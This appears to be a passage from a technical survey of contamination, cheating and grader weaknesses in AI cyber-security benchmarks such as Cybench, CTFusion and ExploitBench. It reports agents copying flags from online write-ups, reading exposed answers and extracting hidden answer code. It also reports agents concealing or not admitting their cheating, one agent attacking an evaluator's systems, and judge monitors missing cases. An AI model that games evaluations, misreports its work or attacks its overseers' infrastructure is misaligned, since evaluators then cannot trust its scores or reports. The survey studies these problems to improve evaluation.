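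Memory is also part of the skill. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only if it lets a system reach its score by a route other than the claimed ability. Knowing how to attack a weak encryption key is legitimate, but knowing the flag is not. Remembering the solution steps for one particular challenge falls somewhere in between and is the hardest kind of memory to detect.

### Text overlap

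The most direct check is to search the training data for text from the benchmark. A common rule removes any training document that shares a run of 13 words with a test item. *MiST* (2026), which describes a language model for security work, used this rule along with other checks and removed about 3.8% of the candidate training samples.

Such a search requires access to the training data, and it misses write-ups that explain the challenge in different words. To measure how many reworded duplicates standard filters miss, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that posed the same problem as a test item in different words. At least 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, had such a duplicate. No standard filter removed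 more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found, and all the filters together removed 11%.

These duplicates can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data in which four of every 10,000 examples were reworded questions from a reasoning benchmark, and scores rose by 10–11 points on questions they had left out of the training data. None of their benchmarks concerned security, but CodeForces resembles CTF competitions in that people publish and discuss solutions afterwards.

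### Canary strings and recited flags

Benchmark authors can put a unique code, called a canary string, in each of their files. Developers can then search for the string and remove those files before training. If a model reproduces the string, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the method fails if developers ignore the string. The method also doesn't cover write-ups, since players have no reason to copy the string into them.

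A flag can work like a canary string because both are hard to guess. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked models for the flags of reverse-engineering challenges, in which the player works out what a program does, giving them the challenge descriptions but no files. On 27 challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high school students, Claude Opus 4.7 recited two complete flags (7.4%) and GPT-5 recited none. Both matched at least four consecutive characters of the flag in 26% of the challenges. On 61 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, no model recited a complete flag, and at most 3.3% of answers matched in part.

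The two complete flags are strong evidence of memorization. The partial matches are weaker evidence, because flags often relate to the challenge's theme. The flag for "target_practice", for example, is a disguised spelling of "you're a master aimer", and a model might guess part of that. The low rate on NYU CTF Bench doesn't rule out contamination, since a model could fail to reproduce an arbitrary string but still have memorized how to solve the challenge.

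An agent's transcript occasionally reveals that it has memorized a challenge. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes agents that wrote out an entire session in one response, including the supposed output of their commands, and ended with a memorized flag. Benkraouda and colleagues note that checking transcripts for such signs catches only the most blatant cases.

### Statistical tests for familiar text

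A membership inference test tries to determine whether a model trained on a given text by measuring how predictable the model finds it. One well-known version, Min-K%, looks only at the K% of tokens that the model considered least likely:

score = average of log P(token | preceding text) over the least likely K% of tokens

A high score means that even the least predictable words were fairly predictable to the model, which suggests that the text was in its training data.

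In practice the signal is weak. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that a text may leave little trace when a model trains on it only once among a huge number of others. The tests can also detect differences unrelated to training. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared older Wikipedia articles that a model had not trained on with newer ones, and Min-K% still separated the two groups because it was detecting the articles' age. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that never consulted the model, and these beat the best published results at telling "seen" from "unseen" texts.

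*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can know a test's false-positive rate without a proper sample of comparable unseen texts. New CTF challenges would not be comparable to old ones, because the two involve different software versions and trends in puzzle design.

Newer training methods make detection harder still. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers. Several tests could then distinguish those questions from the other half, with an AUC of about 73%, and the best test reached 89%. A short period of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, made most of the tests less accurate. But the contaminated model still scored higher, averaging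 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that went through the same stages on clean data.

### Rewritten challenges

Another approach is to change a challenge's appearance but keep its solution, much like the source code rewrites used to test vulnerability detectors. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 Python challenges that strong models could already solve. In one, Dynastic, a program encrypts a message by shifting each letter according to its position, and the agent has to shift the letters back. Renaming the variables or adding useless code around the encryption doesn't change that solution.

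The researchers made 24 versions of each challenge, including the original, and ran 13 model configurations five times on each version. The table shows some of the results, each based on 1,040 attempts.

| Change to the code | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments | 97.0% |
| Unused functions | 94.3% |
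| Loops that never run | 88.5% |
| Useless loops, conditions, functions and comments combined | 64.0% |
| The same combination plus new names | 55.7% |
| Processing with an obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

The agents didn't depend on familiar names. The rewritten code also takes more work to read, so the larger drops are not good evidence of memorization. Agents made about twice as many tool calls on the combined version as on the original. Across all versions, 97.9% of failed attempts ended because the agent ran out of tokens, and only 1.1% ended with three wrong flags.

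The last row is evidence against one kind of memorization, recall of the flag itself. Obfuscation doesn't change the flag, so an agent that had memorized it could have submitted it without reading the code. But the agents failed in more than 70% of attempts, and much of their success came from three challenges that require little more than running the program.

The agents might still have remembered how to solve the challenges, since a remembered method would also work on the rewritten versions. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested whether the benefit of leaked information survives rewriting. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and nothing in the task indicated which was right. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the rest, then compared them on every task. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 6.3 points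 on average across two models and two kinds of task. The benefit was still 6.3 points after paraphrasing and about 4 points after changes to the task's structure.

So an agent that solves a rewritten challenge may still have had help from memory. Singh's figures can't be used to estimate the effect on CTF scores, though, because his tasks were impossible to solve without the leaked answer and because the training data repeated each answer many times.

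Benkraouda and colleagues changed only the names and descriptions of challenges, then retested each model on the ones it had solved. On picoCTF, success fell by at most 5 points. On NYU CTF Bench, renaming the challenges lowered success by 8 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 19 for OpenAI's Codex and 30 for GPT-5. If these drops measured memorization, one would expect them to be larger on picoCTF than on NYU CTF Bench, because models could recite some picoCTF flags.

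Chance probably explains part of the drop. The models had one attempt at each challenge, and the retest included only the challenges they had solved. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving each challenge of a given kind, it will fail about 30% of those it solved before, even if they are unchanged. This matters more on NYU CTF Bench, where the challenges are harder and success is less reliable. Rerunning the unchanged challenges would show how large the effect is.

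### Old challenges and live competitions

Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A lower score on the newer tasks could mean that the model had seen the older ones, or that the newer ones are harder. *PentestEval* (2025) counts 94 to 219 of its 291 vulnerabilities as undisclosed or newer than the cutoff, depending on the model, but acknowledges that it can't check what the models trained on.

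CTFusion uses competitions that are still running, so no write-ups exist yet. Lee and colleagues entered five competitions in 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. They tested three models with two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. All the agents shared one team account, and the software forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge to avoid distorting the competition. Each agent still saw only its own progress, so one agent's success didn't help the others.

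For comparison, Lee and colleagues ran the same agents on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. In both settings an agent had three attempts per challenge, with a budget of about $3 each. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and agent | Old challenges solved (of 180) | Live challenges solved (of 176) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 35 (19.4%) | 17 (9.7%) |
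| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 26 (14.4%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 31 (17.2%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 23 (12.8%) | 10 (5.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 22 (12.2%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 19 (10.6%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Average | 14.4% | 6.3% |

All six combinations did about twice as well on the old challenges, and chance alone probably doesn't explain this. But the live challenges may have been harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives each event a weight based on participation, results and community votes. The average weight was 39.6 for the live competitions and 31.6 for the old ones. Lee and colleagues consider the two groups broadly comparable and treat the weights as only a rough guide, since each weight applies to a whole event. They conclude that they can't separate the effects of difficulty and contamination.

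Adaptive overfitting could also produce a gap, even if the models had never seen a write-up. EnIGMA and D-CIPHER had both reported results on NYU CTF Bench, so their design choices may have happened to suit its challenges.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and told it to begin by searching. Its average success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07% (from 68 to 130 successes in 540 combinations of model and challenge). The logs contained 71 attempts to use published answers, and the agent copied a flag in 63 of them. These copied flags could explain most or all of the 62 extra successes, although the agent may have been able to solve some of those challenges without searching.

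This experiment demonstrates answer lookup, not contamination. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) confuse the two in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*. They call the 71 attempts "memorization events" and report that success fell by 29% after these attempts were removed, but the 29% comes from a third experiment, which did not remove them. Transcript audits have since counted cases of answer lookup in newer models.

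In that experiment, Lee and colleagues told D-CIPHER not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely on its own reasoning. GPT-4.1's successes fell from 26 to 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 23 to 18. Their combined success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, a relative drop of 29%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available.

Lee and colleagues suggest that contamination therefore explains much of the agent's success on the benchmark. But a model can't switch off a memory on request, and nobody knows how it interprets an instruction to do so. It might avoid legitimate knowledge, such as standard attack techniques, or give up sooner. It might also keep using what it remembers, in which case the drop would understate the effect. The drop could also be due to chance, since the difference of 3.9 points would be only about 1.6 standard errors if the two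 runs were independent. A useful control would be to give the same instruction on live challenges, where memory of the solutions could not cause a similar proportional drop.

The three models are also old. Claude Opus 4.7, using D-CIPHER, solved 48% of the reverse-engineering challenges that Benkraouda et al. took from NYU CTF Bench, with a single attempt at each. Newer models may have memorized more write-ups but may also need them less. He et al. report that another agent system, STRIATUM-CTF, finished first among 22 teams in a live university competition, so agents can do well on fresh challenges.

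### Separating difficulty from exposure

A reference model trained before either set of tasks appeared could help separate the two explanations. Suppose neither model has web access, and the model under test scores 60% on old tasks and 40% on new ones, while the reference model scores 50% and 42%.

| | Old tasks | New tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
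| Reference model | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

The reference model had seen neither set, so its 8-point drop estimates how much harder the new tasks are. Subtracting it leaves the part that may come from exposure:

(60 − 40) − (50 − 42) = 12 points

This calculation assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is reasonable here because the models have similar scores. The estimate would hardly change if the difficulty instead reduced both scores by the same proportion. The reference model's score on the new tasks is 84% of its score on the old ones, so without exposure the model under test would have scored 40/0.84, or about 48%, on the old tasks. The estimated effect of exposure would again be about 12 points.

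A reference model much weaker than the model under test would make the result unreliable. If the model under test scored 60% on the old tasks and 40% on the new ones, while the reference model scored 10% and 5%, subtracting the reference model's 5-point drop from the 20-point drop would attribute 15 points to exposure. But if the new tasks halve every model's score, a model that scored 40% on them should have scored 80% on the old tasks even without exposure, so its actual 60% would suggest no benefit from exposure.

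The estimate also needs many tasks, because it combines the sampling errors of four scores. With 180 tasks in each set and independent results, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points, larger than the 12-point effect. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,500 tasks per set, or fewer if the two models tend to solve the same tasks.

CTFusion had no such reference, and it would be hard to find one for challenges from as early as 2017, before capable language models existed. Human teams' original results could be a substitute, since they came before any write-ups, but different competitions attract different teams.

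Competition organizers could avoid the problem by randomly choosing half of their new challenges to publish and keeping the rest secret. The two halves would then differ in difficulty only by chance, so a later model's advantage on the published half would directly estimate the benefit of exposure. The secret half would also provide the comparable unseen sample that statistical tests for memorized text need, and *SoK* (2024) recommends random splits for this purpose. The organizers would have to forgo publishing half their challenges and make sure that no developer trained on the secret ones after testing a model on them.

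## Transcript audits of how agents obtained their answers

The transcript of a run can often show whether an individual solution was legitimate, whereas comparing scores on old and new challenges can only suggest that agents had help. The transcript records every command the agent ran, the output it got back and usually some of its reasoning, so a reader can check where the flag came from. Four teams have audited cyber evaluations this way, and their headline rates range from 0.3% to 37.1%.

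Besides answer lookup and grader gaming, the auditors found agents that read answers that evaluators had left accessible, and agents that probed or attacked the systems running the test.

### How an audit works

People can't read all the transcripts of a large evaluation. The security company Dreadnode had 1,518 of them, with an average of 111 messages each. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, describe how they divided the work:

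1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and judged whether the agent had cheated.
2. A program searched the transcripts for suspicious patterns, such as a web query containing the name of the competition.
3. If the program flagged an action that the judge had passed over, the judge looked at it again in context.
4. A person settled the remaining disagreements and spot-checked the less certain verdicts.

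Kouremetis and colleagues added the pattern search because the judge had missed signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, about the average length. But a pattern search ignores context. Reading a flag file is the goal of a CTF challenge if the file is on the target machine, but it is cheating if the evaluator left the file in the agent's workspace.

According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its judge models raised far fewer false alarms on CTF challenges when they could compare transcripts with the intended solution. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several judge models. It began with deliberately oversensitive ones because a person can discard a false alarm but never sees a case the judges missed.

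In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues measured how often such judges agree with people. One of their tests was whether an agent had access to the answer. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain a real case.

| Judge | Real cases found | Clean transcripts flagged | Found, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
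|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 35 | 152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 21 | 48 |
| Flagged by either | 75% | 20% | 38 | 190 |

This is the base-rate problem again, so an audit without human review could greatly overstate how often agents cheat when cheating is rare. Security tasks are especially difficult to judge. The judges wrongly flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript, probably because hacking involves looking for information that somebody meant to keep hidden. The true error rates may be higher than those in the table, since the human graders could see the judges' verdicts before giving their own.

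Spot checks can easily miss rare cheating. If a share *p* of transcripts contain cheating and a reviewer recognizes a share *s* of those cases, the chance of finding nothing in *n* transcripts is (1 − *ps*)^*n*. When 5% of transcripts contain cheating, a reviewer who recognizes 80% of cases must read about 75 transcripts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, as Mohl and colleagues also calculate. When 0.3% contain cheating, the same reviewer must read about 1,250.

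Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for auditing its transcript. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models didn't reliably admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of cheating in 40% of its cases.

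### Four audits and what they counted

CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for successful cheating and had people confirm each case. The lower bound of 0.3% that Hamin and Edelman report for Cybench comes from four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench had 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them, so its higher rate of 4.8% partly reflects how many tasks had loopholes. CAISI adds that failed attempts were much more common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

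Stein, Brown and colleagues examined only successful runs in their Meerkat study, published in April 2026. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the study found cheating by four models in a total of 16 of 464 successful Cybench transcripts (3.4%).

In Dreadnode's July audit, Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks with web search available. In the baseline condition, which had no instruction about cheating, 78 of 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. They counted any search for a challenge's solution as cheating, even if it found nothing, so cheating may not have contributed to some of the 78 passes.

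AISI's July audit counted attempts to cheat, successful or not, on its own cyber tasks, which have explicit rules. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI regards these as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed cases. In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the agent triggered a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. But AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

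| Audit | Runs | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | All logs | Successful cheating | 0.3% |
| CAISI, CVE-Bench | All logs | Successful cheating | 4.8% |
| Meerkat, Cybench | Successful runs | Successful cheating | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode, Cybench | Successful baseline runs | Any attempt to cheat | 37.1% |
| AISI, own tasks | All runs | Any attempt to cheat | 7.8–14.1% |

These percentages can't be compared directly. Dreadnode's baseline data alone could be reported as three different cheating rates. The 78 passes that involved cheating are 37% of all passes but 15% of all 506 runs, and agents attempted to cheat in 33% of runs.

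Even with the same denominator, Dreadnode's 15% is about 50 times CAISI's 0.3%. Dreadnode tested newer models, gave them dedicated search tools and used a broader definition of cheating, and nobody has measured how much each of these contributed. The difference therefore does not establish that cheating on Cybench became 50 times as common between the two audits.

Instructions also strongly affect how often a model cheats. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat in 43.5% of Dreadnode's baseline runs. That fell to 21.7% when the prompt told it to solve the challenge legitimately and not search for the solution, and to 4.3% when the prompt listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. AISI's 9.1% for the same model lies between the last two figures. A cheating rate therefore describes a model with particular instructions and tools.

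### Whether cheating inflated scores fivefold

In Dreadnode's baseline runs, the pass rate averaged 41.5%, but the solve rate, which counts only clean passes, averaged 26.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated individual scores up to fivefold. The extreme case is GPT-5.4, which passed ten tasks but only two cleanly.

Dividing one rate by the other assumes that the agent would have failed every task on which it took a shortcut. Dreadnode's own data contradict this, because the same models attempted the same tasks under the two anti-cheating instructions, labeled "standard" and "severe" in the table.

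| Model | Baseline passes | Clean at baseline | Clean, standard | Clean, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| 21 models together | 205 | 130 | 174 | 173 |

Claude Opus 4.8's clean solves rose from 8 to 20 when it was told not to cheat. That instruction can't have taught it to solve 12 more challenges, so it must already have been able to solve many of those on which it had taken a shortcut. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model typically differ by no more than about 4 tasks, so chance alone doesn't explain the increase. GPT-5.4's clean solves rose from 2 to 9, so its 10 baseline passes seem to overstate its ability only slightly.

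The last row leaves out Grok 4.20, which ended most of its runs under the standard instruction almost immediately. Kouremetis and colleagues dropped it from that condition but not from the baseline, so their total of 132 clean solves in the baseline covers 22 models, while the 174 under the standard instruction covers 21. With Grok excluded from both conditions, clean solves rise from 130 to 174.

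Results under the severe instruction give a better estimate of the overall inflation. The 21 models had 173 clean solves and 8 passes that involved cheating, so they could apparently solve between 173 and 181 tasks honestly. Their 205 baseline passes exceed that by 13–18%, whereas the baseline solve rate implies an inflation of 58%. The new estimate is still rough, because the severe wording may have discouraged some legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had six fewer clean solves under it than under the standard instruction.

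On a few tasks, though, cheating probably did hide an agent's inability to solve the task. Agents passed the challenges partial-tenacity, robust-cbc and failproof 20 times at baseline, every time with a shortcut. The 129 runs on these tasks under the two instructions produced just one clean solve. A cheated pass is therefore best treated as missing data. Rerunning the task with the shortcut removed is more reliable than counting the pass as a success or a failure.

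### The objection that looking things up is normal

Security professionals routinely look things up, and nobody had told the agents in Dreadnode's baseline not to. CAISI found that it also hadn't forbidden searching for flags and walkthroughs in its Cybench prompts. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models often said it was allowed, and AISI accepts that some of this may be genuine misunderstanding.

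Sometimes the shortcut is good practice. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) describe an agent asked to repair a bug that had come back after an earlier fix. The agent searched the project's history for that fix and copied the approach almost line by line. Le and colleagues call this perfectly reasonable and say that a human developer would have done the same. They blame the benchmark for supplying the history along with the bug.

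Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that ordinary searching can comply with every rule and still make a score meaningless. In one example, a task asked for an efficient sorting procedure. The agent submitted a published design known to be optimal and received full marks, with no sign in the transcript that it had tried to find a design of its own. The score is correct, but it is not evidence that the agent can discover such a procedure.

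Shao and colleagues count a score as misleading only if the answer was available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. This is stricter than Dreadnode's rule, under which an unsuccessful search was enough. Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut inflates a score by subtracting the score on the same task without it. This requires the kind of second run that Dreadnode's instructions happened to provide.

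Whether evaluators should allow searching depends on what they want to measure. Attackers often use known flaws against unpatched machines, and they can read the published exploit, so a test of that threat should arguably let the agent read it too. CAISI agrees that full internet access is the most realistic condition for some tasks. But a high score on such a test would be weak evidence that the agent can find new flaws. Copying a flag from a write-up is harder to defend whatever the test is for, because an attacker can't look up the secrets of a network that nobody has broken into yet.

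As a compromise, CAISI lets agents on cyber tasks install software and visit sites on an approved list. It had seen agents use the internet legitimately, for instance to read documentation or consult a database of factored numbers.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators count cheating can affect a result more than anything else. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Its tasks involve software in general, not only security. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

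| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving out the runs affected by cheating made the confidence interval very wide, because it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

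METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors, based on the general trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Dreadnode's results suggest that the usual rule can be much too harsh, but METR had no second set of runs with the shortcuts removed, so it couldn't tell how many of the affected tasks the model could have completed without them.

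### Tracing where a flag came from

The four audits look for signs of cheating and treat every other pass as clean. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) instead check whether the transcript contains evidence of an attack. Their software finds where the flag first appears, and a judge model identifies the first step that really exploits the target. The flag counts as supported by an attack if it came from the target after that step. If the flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning, a person decides whether the agent worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

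The audit covered six models and 240 challenges from four collections, in which the agents recovered 1,056 flags. An observed attack supported 72.9% of these flags. Agents worked out another 10.9% by reasoning that human reviewers accepted as legitimate. The remaining 16.2% lacked adequate support, and on Cybench that share was 31.0%.

That is close to Dreadnode's 37.1% on the same benchmark, but the main cause differs. Dreadnode's agents had typically searched the web. In Milner and colleagues' data, agents got 151 of the roughly 171 unsupported flags from the challenge environment itself without demonstrating an attack, and only 17 from memory or an outside source. An agent that comes across an exposed flag hasn't necessarily broken a rule, and the remedy is to repair the challenge. Some of the 151 may also be legitimate solutions that the judge missed, since security researchers who rechecked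 a sample agreed with only 86.7% of these verdicts.

Human reviewers concluded that agents had recalled just nine flags from training, but contamination may have helped agents find others. If an agent remembers a write-up and then carries out the attack it describes, the attack appears in the transcript, so the method counts the flag as supported.

Tracing how an agent obtained a flag requires the whole sequence of events. Milner and colleagues also tried a simple detector that looked for keywords in the command that produced the flag. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could not distinguish them. Dreadnode's pattern search avoids this problem because it only selects actions for closer review.

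Counting only flags with an observed attack lowered all six models' scores by similar amounts, but the correlation between the old and new rankings was just 0.60. This can happen when models' scores are close. The new ranking isn't necessarily fairer, because the strict count also excludes flags that agents legitimately worked out by reasoning.

### Patches that stop the crash but leave the bug

An agent can also pass without taking a forbidden shortcut, because the grader checks too little. Many benchmarks for repairing vulnerabilities rerun the input that used to crash the program and accept the patch if the crash is gone. Le and colleagues tested whether such patches actually fix the bug. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests that the maintainers added when they fixed each bug. The agents couldn't see these tests.

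Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only 60.7%, so about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the tests. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.0, the figures were 77.7% and 43.8%. Newer models are improving on both measures, but a benchmark that checks only for the crash is nearly saturated, while the maintainers' tests still leave plenty of room for improvement.

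One of the bugs is in PHP's range function, which produces a list of values between two endpoints. Certain combinations of endpoints, such as a number and an empty array, made it crash. One possible patch returns an error whenever the endpoints have different types. This stops the crash and passes all of PHP's older tests, but it also rejects a number paired with a numeral in quotation marks, which PHP is supposed to accept. The maintainers' test checks that case. Le and colleagues argue that a patch that hides a flaw and breaks a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance.

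*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap with 11 agents and 213 tasks. The three best agents stopped the original crash more than 97% of the time. Their success rate fell to 75–82% when tested on other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and to about half when the tests also checked that the program still worked properly. Across all 11 agents, checking only the original crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. That factor may not hold for ordinary bugs, because the study deliberately chose bugs whose proper fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so patching the place where the program crashed is usually wrong.

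They also looked for memorized patches. On an earlier benchmark, about 25% of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. Memorization could explain this, but many fixes just add a single missing check, which two competent programmers might write in much the same way.

Transcript audits won't catch most of these failures, since an agent that patches the wrong place may have misunderstood the bug without cheating. Better tests can catch them, but stricter grading can also reject correct fixes. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, an agent fixed the bug correctly and improved an existing test. The grader recorded a failure because the agent's changes to the test file prevented it from adding the maintainers' version of that test. Maintainers' tests can also reject reasonable designs that differ from their own, as some of the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified did, so the 60.7% may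 somewhat understate the share of bugs Claude Opus 4.7 fixed.

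## Security benchmarks at their ceiling since 2025

Cheating and weak graders explain some high scores, but models have also improved so much that several security benchmarks can no longer separate the best models. The benchmarks' creators had mostly prepared for the opposite problem, scores too low to compare.

### Cybench and CyberGym

When Zhang and colleagues released Cybench in 2024, they intended it to "remain relevant for years to come". Most of its 40 challenges were too hard for the eight models they tested, so they split each challenge into smaller questions, such as which file contains the login details. An agent that never reached the flag could still earn partial credit. Partial credit helps distinguish weak agents from one another, but not agents that find every flag.

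By July 2026, models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far outperforming the older tests, which included scripted hacking challenges and searches for old bugs, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. His team had written the tests off as "totally saturated" by late 2025. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it has a commercial interest in making these claims.

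Cybench is near its ceiling for the best models but still separates weaker ones. In the audit by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 of the 23 challenges cleanly when told not to cheat, but the average pass rate was only 41.5%. The benchmark could therefore still help someone choose between cheaper models.

A perfect score on Cybench should be possible, unlike on SWE-bench Verified, because Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every challenge and set up automatic checks that the scripts still work.

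CyberGym has many more tasks, but an agent gets full credit for crashing a program in the right way, so its score can't distinguish an agent that stops at the crash from one that could go on to take over the machine. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) recounts that some of CyberGym's creators joined researchers from other institutions to test that further step and published ExploitGym in May 2026.

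### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), another benchmark from May 2026, gives credit for each stage of an attack. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The agent receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the patch, but no input that triggers the flaw. An agent can demonstrate up to 16 capabilities at five levels.

| Level | What the agent must do | How the grader checks it |
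|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw (2 capabilities) | Make V8 run the code that the patch changed | Records which lines run |
| Trigger it (3) | Make the vulnerable version misbehave | Compares it with the patched version |
| Gain control inside the sandbox (4) | For example, read and write V8's own area of memory | Hides a random number there and asks for it |
| Escape the sandbox (5) | For example, read and write the program's other memory | Repeats the test outside V8's area |
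| Take over (2) | Redirect the program and run the attacker's code | For redirection, picks a destination the agent can't know in advance |

The sandbox confines a faulty script to V8's own memory. The hidden numbers change on every attempt, so an agent can't pass by repeating a value it saw earlier.

ExploitGym gives the agent more help at the start by supplying an input that triggers the flaw. It also covers more kinds of software, including the Linux kernel. But Lee and Brumley point out that its scoring is all or nothing, so an agent that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first. They also note that a language model judges whether the exploit worked.

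In Lee and Brumley's tests, the eight publicly available models reached the patched code for nearly every flaw. They often caused crashes when the flaw involved WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, but rarely when it was in V8's compiler. Of the eight, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code on the target, for one flaw and only when using OpenAI's agent software. Mythos Preview, which wasn't public, ran its own code for 18 of the 41 flaws.

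The gap closed within four months. OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Alex Goryachev reports that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. That score isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 flaws. No whole number of flaws out of 41 gives that percentage, so it must include partial credit or average several runs.

OpenAI reported much lower scores for GPT-6 Astra on two other tests, with 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The 61-point drop from the original ExploitBench to the rebuilt version could mean the model had learned about the older vulnerabilities in training. Lee and Brumley had also published their test environments and the public models' transcripts, although these contain almost no complete exploits.

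The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Comparison with an older reference model would hardly help test this, because the original set goes back to 2024 and models that old would probably score near zero on both sets. Either way, 39.0% is the better estimate of how well GPT-6 Astra can attack recently disclosed flaws.

### The difference between 95% and 99%

Suppose one agent would solve 95% of all possible tasks of some kind and another would solve 99%. The first fails five times as often. On a 40-task benchmark, they would average 38 and 39.6 solved tasks, a gap of 1.6. If results are independent, the standard deviation of that gap is:

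sqrt(40 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 1.5 tasks

The real difference between the agents is about as large as the chance variation. They would tie about 18% of the time, and the weaker agent would score higher about 6% of the time. A larger benchmark can show which agent is better.

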